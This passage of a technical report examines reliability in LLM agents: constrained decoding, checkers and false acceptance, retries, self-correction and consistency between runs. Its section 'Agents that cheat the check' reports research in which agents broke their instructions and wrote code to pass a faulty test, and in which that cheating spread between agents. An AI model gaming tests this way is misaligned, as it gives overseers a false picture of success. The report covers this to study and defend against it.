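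A check that compared this booking only with the agent's starting information would pass it, so the check has to read the current date as well. Khan tested two ways to prevent such errors. Locking the shared record while an agent worked multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting agents work freely and rejecting results based on outdated information was much cheaper. It added about 8% to costs on one set of tasks and had no clear added cost on the others. The harness still has to run the check immediately before the booking, because an update that arrives after the check can't stop the booking.

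### What logs and replay add

For every run, Mandl and colleagues record the starting state, the agent's actions, the results of each check and the accepted state, along with the conditions, prompt, model version and settings. If an auditor later asks why the company accepted the new account-number check, the record shows which tests it passed and which version of the requirement applied, so the auditor doesn't need the model to write the same code again.

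A detailed enough log also allows replay, in which software takes each model response and tool result from the log instead of producing it again. Some workflow systems, called durable-execution engines, use replay to recover from interruptions. Suppose the shop's server crashes after paying a refund but before sending the email. Replay can bring the agent back to that point without paying again if the log recorded the payment. If the server crashed after the payment but before the log entry, the harness would have to check with the payment service whether the refund went through.

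Engineers can use replay to study a failed run step by step, even when a hosted model can't repeat its own answers. But replay can only reproduce logged responses. If an engineer changes the prompt to see whether the agent would now succeed, the model has to generate a new response, which can vary again.

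## Do output constraints cost correct answers?

Masking guarantees a format, but engineers have argued since 2024 about whether it also makes answers less accurate. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, published that year, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a strict format such as JSON. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts the loss at 10% to 30% and suggests it may occur because the format forces the model to fill in the answer before it has finished reasoning. The company that makes Outlines, an open-source masking library, replied that the comparison was unfair because the prompts weren't equivalent.

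In an example from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026), a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 for *x*, using a JSON format with a single field for the answer. It wrote 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. When it could write out its working first, it correctly answered 14. The mask may have caused the error by changing the odds of each token, or the format may have caused it by leaving no room for working. Experiments from 2026 help to separate these explanations.

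### How masking shifts the odds

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses five-bit strings to show how a mask changes the odds. The format allows 17 strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, so an initial 0 can be followed only by more 0s. Suppose the model writes each of the 32 possible strings with probability 1/32.

One way to impose the format is to let the model write freely and discard invalid strings until it produces a valid one. This keeps the relative probabilities of the valid strings unchanged, and statisticians call it conditioning. Each of the 17 strings then has a probability of 1/17.

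Masking gives a different result. Both 0 and 1 are valid first bits, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, the mask blocks 1 at every later step, so the model has to write 00000. That string therefore appears half the time. After a 1, the mask blocks nothing, so each of the 16 strings starting with 1 has a probability of 1/32.

The distortion arises because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach it. Writing freely, the model has a 1 in 16 chance of producing a valid string if it starts with 0 and is certain to produce one if it starts with 1. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that the possible distortion at each step depends on how much this chance varies among the permitted tokens. If the chance is the same for every permitted token, masking and conditioning give the same result.

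The effect can be large in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) asked a model to complete a line that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model's first choice was `matrix_rank`, which PyTorch has since removed, and its second was the current name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. The mask allowed `matrix`, because other functions start that way, but then blocked `rank`, so the model wrote `matrix_power`, which computes something else. The mask raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.20% to 57.70%.

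### Why the right answer never becomes less likely

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that masking cannot make the right answer less likely if the mask permits that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning are the same with and without the mask.

Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the right answer without a mask. Suppose it has written the first part of that answer correctly, and let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of all the tokens that the mask permits at the next step, *t*. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by *Z*ₜ, so the probability of the whole answer, which is *T* tokens long, becomes

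*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_*T*).

Each *Z*ₜ is at most 1, so the result is at least *P*. It is greater than *P* if the mask blocks any token the model might otherwise have written along the way.

This theorem holds for the five-bit strings even though masking distorts their probabilities. For 10110, the mask blocks nothing, so every *Z*ₜ is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. For 00000, *Z*ₜ is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so the probability becomes 1/32 ÷ 1/16, or 1/2. The 15 invalid strings had a combined probability of 15/32. Masking gives all of it to 00000, whereas conditioning would divide it equally among the valid strings.

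Masking never lowers a valid string's probability, but it can raise some more than others. If the right answer is 10110, masking leaves its probability at 3.1%, while conditioning would raise it to 5.9%. In the PyTorch example, masking raised the right function's probability from 19.21% to 20.12%, but a wrong function became more probable than the right one.

This can still harm an agent. Without the mask, the agent would usually call a function that no longer exists, get an error message, and try again. With the mask, it usually calls a function that does exist, so it never gets that error. Voting wouldn't help, because `matrix_power` would usually win.

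### Constraints on format, validity and reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues also ran experiments on eleven open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. They separate three kinds of constraint:

- A format constraint requires a layout such as JSON but allows any text as the answer.
- A validity constraint also rules out answers that can't be right, such as a word of three letters when the task calls for four.
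- A reasoning constraint dictates part of the model's working.

In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. The scores below are for models that reasoned freely and then wrote only the answer in JSON.

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
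| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format constraint made little difference to these models, but the validity constraint helped all ten that attempted the task. For the names Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca, one model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". When the mask required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". Other gains came only from presentation, such as writing "hene" instead of "H E N E", and ordinary code could have made the same change afterwards.

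The format constraint appeared to help much more when the models also had to put their reasoning inside the JSON. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 23.1% to 86.7%. Strict scoring probably explains much of this gain, because a right answer counted as wrong if the model added anything around the JSON, such as code-block markers. A harder version with eight names gives a fairer test for Qwen3-8B, which followed the format every time even without the constraint. It scored 34.4% both with and without it.

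Where the model reasoned affected scores far more for some models than for others. With format and validity constraints both on, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% on the four-name task when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% and 95.7%, respectively.

The theorem does not protect against a bad reasoning constraint, because requiring one line of reasoning can exclude others that lead to the right answer. When Nguyen and colleagues made models begin with "Let's think step by step", scores on mathematics problems generally rose, but Qwen3.5-4B's score on a 2026 competition fell by 6.6%.

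### Whether the prompt or the mask causes the loss

A model that has to produce JSON usually gets both a prompt that asks for it and a mask that enforces it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of the two separately, using six open models and questions in mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% when the models answered freely, 57.3% when a prompt asked for one of four formats, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced the format. The prompt therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. Another analysis, cited in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), found that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

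Reddy and colleagues found that using a mask to enforce JSON output lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 percentage points across the six models they tested. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 71.4% of the time with a plain prompt, 71.2% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 43.6% when a mask enforced it.

Part of this conflict comes from scoring. In that comparison, an unmasked answer counted as right even if its JSON was unreadable. In their main results, Reddy and colleagues also required valid JSON, and the same model scored 40.4% with a prompt asking for JSON and 43.6% with the mask. For software that needs readable JSON, the mask was slightly better than a prompt alone, but the model did far better than either when it answered freely.

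The loss also depends on the task and format. In Lee and colleagues' results, masking caused larger losses than average on mathematics in JSON, the combination that Reddy and colleagues tested. On that combination, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 12.7 when a mask was added.

Neither set of results contradicts the theorem, which applies only if the model's working stays the same. In both experiments the mask covered the working, so it could change it. Lee and colleagues found an extreme case in GPT-5.4 nano. A prompt asking for XML, another structured format, lowered its mathematics score by less than three points, but an XML mask lowered it by 59. Instead of an answer, the model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A JSON mask caused no comparable drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model to produce structured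 output mainly in JSON.

### Valid calls with the wrong contents

Masking helps most when the model knows the answer but writes it in the wrong form. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks such as copying details from a receipt or calling a tool. The mask raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 79% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for every model. Two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text wrote them as numbers with the mask and got every value right.

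One task required two tool calls, a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without the mask, because the schema accepted a single call. A stricter schema could have required a second call but couldn't have ensured that the call was useful. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one of the masks and received full marks, although the body of its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

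Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that a mask can also make the content of a small model's output worse. Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, including arithmetic, logic and keeping track of objects. The test compared a prompt that asked for JSON with a mask that allowed only a JSON object containing the answer.

| Share of outputs | Prompt only | Mask |
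|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in valid JSON | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in valid JSON | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The mask reduced usable right answers by only one point, because many of the right answers it eliminated had been in JSON that software couldn't read. But it greatly increased the number of wrong answers that would pass a format check. A harness can retry unreadable output, but a readable wrong answer wouldn't trigger a retry. The losses were largest in arithmetic, where right answers in any format fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. The effect also varied by model, and SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with the mask.

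Ray then tested a task closer to an agent's work. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calls to a calendar tool. With the prompt alone, every call fitted the schema and 91.5% were right. With the mask, every call still fitted, but only 48.0% were right. Almost all the new errors were wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a valid call that booked 180 minutes.

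This result is hard to reconcile with the theorem. If the model already writes valid calls, a mask that blocks only invalid ones should rarely block anything, and accuracy should barely change. Something else must have differed between the two set-ups. The masking software may have been stricter than the schema, for instance by requiring a fixed field order or particular spacing. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but found that SmolLM2's accuracy under a mask depended on which program ran the model. An engineer should therefore test with the same model, schema and software that the agent will use, and measure how many answers are correct as well as how many are valid.

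### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The simplest remedy is to let the model work out its answer before any constraint applies. Ray tried this in a smaller study of four models, with 20 examples of each type of task. With a mask that allowed only the answer, 26.8% of outputs were both right and usable. This rose to 36.5% with an added field for a short explanation, and to 40.7% when the model could reason freely before formatting the answer.

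In one version of this method, the model answers in ordinary text, and a second call puts the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues compared this with having the model reason and answer in the required format from the start, across 72 combinations of model, task and format. Accuracy was significantly higher with the two-call method in 42 combinations and significantly lower in two. The method roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait for the second call. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before it writes the formatted output raised accuracy more on average, but lowered it significantly in 11 of the 72 combinations.

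Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, do the same job in a single call. The model reasons freely until it produces a particular token, which turns on the mask for the answer. In their later experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens. However, the format is guaranteed only if the mask turns on. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes how a model can use up its token limit while still reasoning and leave an empty answer. A model may also answer without reasoning first, and if the software applies the mask only when reasoning ends, the answer is never constrained.

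Reddy and colleagues' method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, also uses two calls. The model first writes a free draft, then reads it while writing the masked output. In the equation example, a model would normally begin with a word such as "Ok", so the mask has to force the opening brace that JSON requires. After reading a draft that contains the answer, the model gives the required tokens much higher probabilities, so the mask changes the distribution less.

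Drafting an answer first and copying it into the required format in a second call raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the 500 mathematics problems from 43.6% to 52.8%. The copying was still unreliable. The model's drafts were right 71.4% of the time, but about a quarter of the right drafts led to wrong final answers, and the second call almost never corrected a wrong draft. In timed tests of four models, the method took 13% to 46% longer than masking alone.

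### Correcting the odds

Other researchers keep the mask but try to restore the original relative probabilities of valid outputs. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again does this exactly, but it can be very slow. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for 500 test scripts for a database program, and only two followed the required grammar.

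Their own method starts with a masked output, cuts it off at a random point, and has the model write a new ending under the mask. It keeps either the old version or the new one, based on how probable each is under the model and how likely masking is to produce each. With enough repetitions, the results approach true conditioning, but each repetition requires the model to generate more text.

AdapTrack, the system from the PyTorch example, goes back when the mask blocks the model's most likely continuation. When `rank` is blocked, it usually deletes `matrix` too and starts again, which gives it a good chance of reaching `linalg.matrix_rank`. Li and colleagues report that it completed up to 39% more function names correctly than ordinary masking on code from real projects. On two general programming tests, the improvement was at most 8%.

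Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate, for each permitted token, the chance that the language model will complete a valid output after choosing it. Their system, SHIM, multiplies the token's probability by that estimate. For the five-bit strings, the ideal estimates are 1/16 for an initial 0 and 1 for an initial 1, which change the even split to 1/17 and 16/17. SHIM needs 1,000 sample outputs and a few minutes of training for each grammar, and then takes at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking. One version came at least as close to true conditioning as plain masking did on 12 of 14 small grammars, but it did worse on one of four database queries.

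These corrections bring sampling closer to conditioning, but the answer can still be wrong. They restore the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, even when a wrong one is the most likely. They also can't recover reasoning that the format left no room for.

### Constraining the answer or the reasoning

Much of the disagreement arises from differences in how much of the output the mask covers. If it covers only the answer, and permits the right one, the theorem applies. If it also covers the working, the model may reason differently, and accuracy can fall sharply. Even a rule meant only for layout can affect the reasoning. Lee and colleagues' XML format didn't allow the signs < and > inside the reasoning, so a model solving an inequality had to write it some other way. A format with no room for working removes the written reasoning altogether, and forcing a tool call can also do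 this if the model then skips its reasoning.

In the shop, the agent could first work out in ordinary text which item the customer means. The mask would apply only when the agent filled in the refund tool's fields, so it wouldn't make the agent less likely to choose the kettle. The tool still couldn't pay $10 to the customer with the scratched kettle, however well the agent reasoned.

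## When can a check or a retry be trusted?

Even if the agent reasons freely before it fills in the refund tool, it may pick the toaster, so the shop will still want to check its choice. The checker can reject a right output, which usually leads only to another attempt, or pass a wrong one, which engineers call false acceptance. False acceptance does more harm because the retry loop stops and the wrong output takes effect.

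### How false acceptance limits accuracy

Suppose an agent is right 40% of the time, and its checker passes 90% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 400 are right, and 360 of those pass. Of the 600 wrong answers, 282 pass. The checker therefore accepts 642 answers, of which 56% are right.

In general, let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the rate at which right answers pass, and *f* the rate at which wrong ones do. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

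*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Retrying until an answer passes doesn't raise this share, because each retry is a new draw with the same odds. The first answer to pass still has a 56% chance of being right, and retries only make it more likely that some answer passes. In this example, one attempt produces an answer that is both right and accepted 36% of the time, three attempts do so 53.5% of the time, and no number of attempts gets above 56%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that this ceiling holds when attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. A retry that includes a useful error message can exceed it, because the message raises *p*.

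The ceiling on accuracy rises most when the checker accepts fewer wrong answers. If it passed only 5% of wrong answers, 92% of accepted answers would be right. If it passed every right answer but still passed 47% of wrong ones, only 59% of accepted answers would be right.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already described this ceiling. Its experiments used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems whose original tests miss many bugs. Models wrote at least 200 programs per problem, and a much larger set of tests then checked the ones that passed the original tests. Even with unlimited retries, several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

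An answer that passes only after many attempts is also more likely to be wrong. An agent usually passes easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where more of the passing answers are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong program that passed, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, even with no penalty for the attempts. For some weak models, when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a working one, it was best not to try.

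Switching to a stronger model also changes the checker's error rate. Using the same programs, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This need not contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who measured a different quantity, the share of passing programs that were wrong. Suppose GPT-4o is right 90% of the time, Vicuna is right 10% of the time, and every right program passes. Then about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. An engineer who switches models therefore has to measure *f* again.

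A checker can lower the number of successes if the agent gets only one attempt. Iyengar examined an agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of real software faults. Discarding the fixes that a model check rated unlikely to work reduced this to 25.1%, because the check also rejected good fixes and the agent couldn't try again. Such a check may still be worthwhile when the agent makes payments, because doing nothing is safer than paying the wrong amount.

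### Asking the same checker again

A model check can give different verdicts on the same output, so an engineer might call it several times and take the majority verdict. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives conditions under which this works: the calls must be independent, and the check must pass every right output at least two-thirds of the time and every wrong one at most one-third. The chance that the majority of *N* calls is wrong is then at most *e*^(−*N*/18), which is below 1% for 83 calls.

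Taking the majority of repeated calls lowers the ceiling when some wrong answers are convincing enough to pass most of the time. Iyengar's example starts from the 56% ceiling above. In it, 60% of wrong answers are convincing and pass three calls in four, while the other 40% pass one call in 20, so a single call passes 47% of wrong answers overall. With a majority of many calls, the convincing ones almost always pass and the others almost never do, so *f* rises from 47% to 60%. *t* stays at 90%, because 90% of right answers always pass and 10% never do. The ceiling therefore falls to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36), or 50%.

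The majority vote lowers the ceiling only if it increases acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones. If each right answer instead had a 60% chance of passing each call, a majority vote over many calls would accept nearly all of them, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53% despite the higher *f*.

The voting rule matters too. In the example where the ceiling falls to 50%, requiring three out of three calls to pass an answer would raise the ceiling to 70%. If a single pass from any call were enough, every wrong answer would eventually be accepted, and only 37.5% of accepted answers would be right. A harness applies this second rule by accident if it lets an agent resubmit unchanged work until a model check approves it.

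With real model judges, taking a majority vote had a smaller or a positive effect. Iyengar used verdicts from eight models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, picking a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one call to a majority of nine raised false acceptance from 50.7% to 53.4%, but changed the share of problems with a right final answer by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a majority of nine cut false acceptance by a quarter and raised the final score by 1.2 to 4.8 points. The extra calls were therefore worthwhile only on GPQA, and an engineer could find this out only by trying them on answers already known to be right or wrong.

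### When a flag is worth a retry

When a checker flags an answer, replacing it with a new attempt can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. The retry pays off only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Let *q* be the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, *R* the share of those that the retry repairs, and *D* the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. The condition is *qR* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or

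*q* > *D* / (*R* + *D*).

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tested a checker that triggered retries on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The checker flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retrying repaired 58 of the wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the right ones, for a net gain of eight problems, which was not statistically significant. At those rates, 85.9% of the checker's flags had to be correct for retries to break even, and 87.6% were.

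Hegde estimates that a perfect checker with the same number of retries would have solved only 66 more problems, a gain of five percentage points. Doubling the repair rate would have added about as many. The figures are for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old model that solved only 28% of the problems at its first attempt, so another model's break-even point could be very different. But the formula applies to any model, and it is a reason to measure how often retries repair or spoil answers, as well as the checker's accuracy.

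A model that can tell its answer is wrong can't necessarily fix it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, showed three older models their own wrong solutions to harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its errors but repaired only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10% of its errors but repaired 29%. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three, repaired the smallest share, 17%. That is five of only 30 errors, which is too few to establish the difference behind Li's conclusion that stronger models make deeper errors.

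### Self-correction without outside evidence

The easiest check is to ask the model to review its own answer. An influential early test, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that this usually made answers worse. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. When the experimenters used the true answers to stop the review as soon as the model was right, its score rose to 97.5%. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on true answers in this way.

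The retry condition explains why a review is risky for an accurate model. Reviewing every answer amounts to flagging every answer as wrong, and at 95.5% accuracy only 4.5% of those flags are correct. To raise accuracy, the review would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

Huang and colleagues also found that some published gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the request for a revision contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. When the first prompt included them, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

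Later results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods, some using outside tools. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, reasoning questions and word games. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models. The table gives some of their results for correction without outside evidence.

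| Study | Model and task | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie and colleagues | Average of several models, GSM8K, Reflexion method | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Tie and colleagues | Average of several models, GSM8K, CoVe method | 86.5% | 92.2% |
| Stav and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, logic puzzles | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% |
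| Zhang | Qwen2.5-7B, yes-or-no reading questions | 80.8% | 72.3% |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% |

In Reflexion, the model writes a critique of its attempt and tries again. In CoVe, it drafts an answer, writes questions to test the draft, answers them and then revises the draft.

Part of the disagreement comes from how easy the answers are to check. In Stav and colleagues' logic puzzles, the model must find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula, which is much easier to confirm than to find. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of these puzzles. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Self-correction worked best on the logic puzzles, where engineers needed it least because code could check the answers perfectly.

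The effect of asking a model to revise its answer also depends on the task and the wording of the request. In Zhang's experiments, revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, but for only 10 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison of five prompts on the reading questions, all five lowered average accuracy, and prompts that pushed the model harder to change its answer lowered it more. The procedure differed between some models, so these counts don't provide a clean ranking.

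Some apparent corrections don't come from better reasoning. If software can't read the first answer, that answer counts as wrong, so a readable second answer looks like a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from real changes of answer. Where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability usually affected the score more than changes in the answers did. Two very large models gained up to 27.5 percentage points from revision, and none of the gain came from replacing a readable wrong answer with a right one. They also used constrained decoding to extract a readable answer from reasoning that the models had already written, which typically removed 71% of the effect they had attributed to readability.

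Unreadable or cut-off first answers may also explain the largest gain in the table, by Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The model started at 17.4% in Zhang's experiment but scored 81.6% without any correction in Tie and colleagues' sample of the same test. An engineer who sees a gain like this should fix the answer format before adding a second call.

Revising only some answers can avoid part of the damage. Zhang trained a small classifier to predict, from the first answer, whether a revision would help. With it, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.0% on the reading questions, above both figures in the table. But on a test of causal reasoning, Qwen3-Coder-30B got none of the gains from revision when the classifier was used. It scored 56.1%, compared with 83.7% when it revised every answer. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory.

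### Correction from tests, tools and documents

Outside evidence gives the model information that its first attempt lacked. In Tie and colleagues' experiments, Reflexion scored 67.6% on GSM8K without tools and 89.9% with them. In their runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three harder tests, RARR, which searches for documents and edits the answer to fit them, repaired 47.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of right ones. CoVe, which uses no outside evidence, repaired 40.8% and spoiled 7.5%. By the retry condition, revising every answer with RARR raises accuracy if the model starts below about 91%, while CoVe raises it only if the model starts below about 84%.

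Tools don't guarantee improvement. CRITIC, another method that uses them, lowered the GSM8K score from 86.5% to 77.5%. Tie and colleagues used only about 100 questions per test, and some of the gains in their text don't match their table, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

Even perfectly accurate feedback helps only if the model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met exact rules, such as a set number of words with certain phrases included. After each draft, code reported every rule the text still broke, and the model could revise up to eight times. The code never passed a wrong text, so the highest possible success rate was 100%, and the results depended only on whether the model could produce a text that passed.

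Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the word-count tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 79.4% of the time and Qwen3 32B only 30.0%, so size alone didn't determine success. Llama also did far better than other small models when revising the same text, so the gap didn't come from better first drafts. Failing models often exactly repeated one of their earlier drafts, and runs that did this were much less likely to succeed later. Code can easily detect such a repeat, so a harness could then stop and pass the task to another model or a person.

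### Checks that miss the fault

A checker may rarely catch one type of error, and its average error rate may not show this. Hegde's checker looked mainly for signs of trouble in the model's working, such as false equations and unexplained numbers. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model calculated 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. The checker passed this answer. Every equation is true, but the problem gives no reason to multiply 16 by 3, and the right answer is $18. Two-thirds of the model's wrong answers contained no false equation. The checker flagged 12% of the answers that, like this one, followed a wrong plan, compared with 18% of right answers.

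Hegde then tried a check that used more than the written working. Code changed one number in the problem and applied the model's original steps to it, and the model also solved the changed problem afresh. If the two results differed, the original answer failed. In one problem, when a price changed from $2 to $5, the original steps gave $205 but the model's fresh answer was $450, so the answer failed. Answers that passed this check were right 61% of the time, compared with 32% of all the answers tested. But the check also failed 46% of right answers, because the model often got the changed problem wrong. A pass was therefore useful evidence that an answer was right, but a failure was too weak as evidence to justify a retry.

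Incomplete tests have similar gaps, which are larger for some problems than for others. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of their false acceptances to a minority of problems that had poor tests. In a set of harder programming problems, Iyengar found no false acceptances on most problems and many on a few. A team that looks only at the average false-acceptance rate may trust its tests on the tasks where they are weakest.

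Tests written by the agent itself may be worse, because one misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. An agent that calculates $16,600 for Ava's share of the partnership would probably also write a test that expects $16,600. The false acceptance rate for that error would be close to 100%, even if the tests were good at catching typing mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open how far their results apply to tests written by models.

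A separate model judge can miss the same faults, as happened with the wrong answers that six of eight judges accepted. Its reliability also varies with the task and the model it judges. Iyengar had a group of models score the answers, then chose the answer with the highest combined score. On MATH-500, the chosen answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with 81% with accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% with a single verdict.

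Scores can also drift when the agent's model changes. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong answers from a stronger Llama model more often than those from a weaker one. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did so. Resetting the mark requires answers that people have labelled right or wrong. The shop could label a few hundred past refunds and count how many wrong ones its checker passes. It would need many wrong ones, because even if the checker passed none of 30, it could still have a true error rate of almost 10% on wrong refunds.

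### Agents that cheat the check

An agent can also exploit a fault in the check to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code to satisfy the faulty test. In the formula above, *t* was zero, so retrying until a program passed could only produce an incorrect program.

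When agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Thirty of 68 agents cheated when given one extra sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with four of 68 without it. An engineer who tells an agent that it is finished once the tests pass may therefore be encouraging it to cheat. Protecting the test files from changes would not have stopped the cheating, because the cheats were in the submitted programs.

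Cheating also spread between agents that could read each other's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Some agents copied the behavior even when the cheat had been caught. A model reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so the cheats in the shared record were nearly always marked as rejected, but 59 of 172 agents that saw one still went on to cheat. A harness can avoid this by hiding rejected work from other agents.

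The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. Every problem had a test that honest work couldn't pass, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cheat when the tests are sound.

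Reporting the fault early made a large difference. After an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating, 20% of agents cheated if a teammate's cheat carried no label, compared with 82% if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

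## Does less variation between runs mean fewer errors?

When no check is reliable, engineers may look at how consistently an agent behaves, such as whether it handles the same refund the same way every time. More consistent agents succeed more often on average, but making an agent more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

### What steady runs have in common

Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, for 1,140 runs, and scored each pair of runs in two ways. The first score compares the order of the tools by counting the changes needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from one. If one run searches emails, looks up a contact and books a meeting, and another skips the lookup, they differ by one step in three and score 0.67.

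The second score compares arguments, the values that the agent passes to each tool. It is the number of values that two calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two bookings with the same date and time but different titles share two of four distinct values, so they score 0.5.

The average score was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because a single different title can halve the argument score.

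When a model's tool order on a task scored at least 0.90 for consistency, it succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when the score was lower. The argument score had no significant link with success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. The marking scheme partly explains both results. A run failed if it left out a required tool, so skipping one lowered both consistency and success. But most arguments didn't affect the mark. For example, the email to Alice had to reach her address and mention 3pm, but any wording would do. In the shop, a refund of $78 instead of $48 would be wrong even though it used the same tools in the same order.

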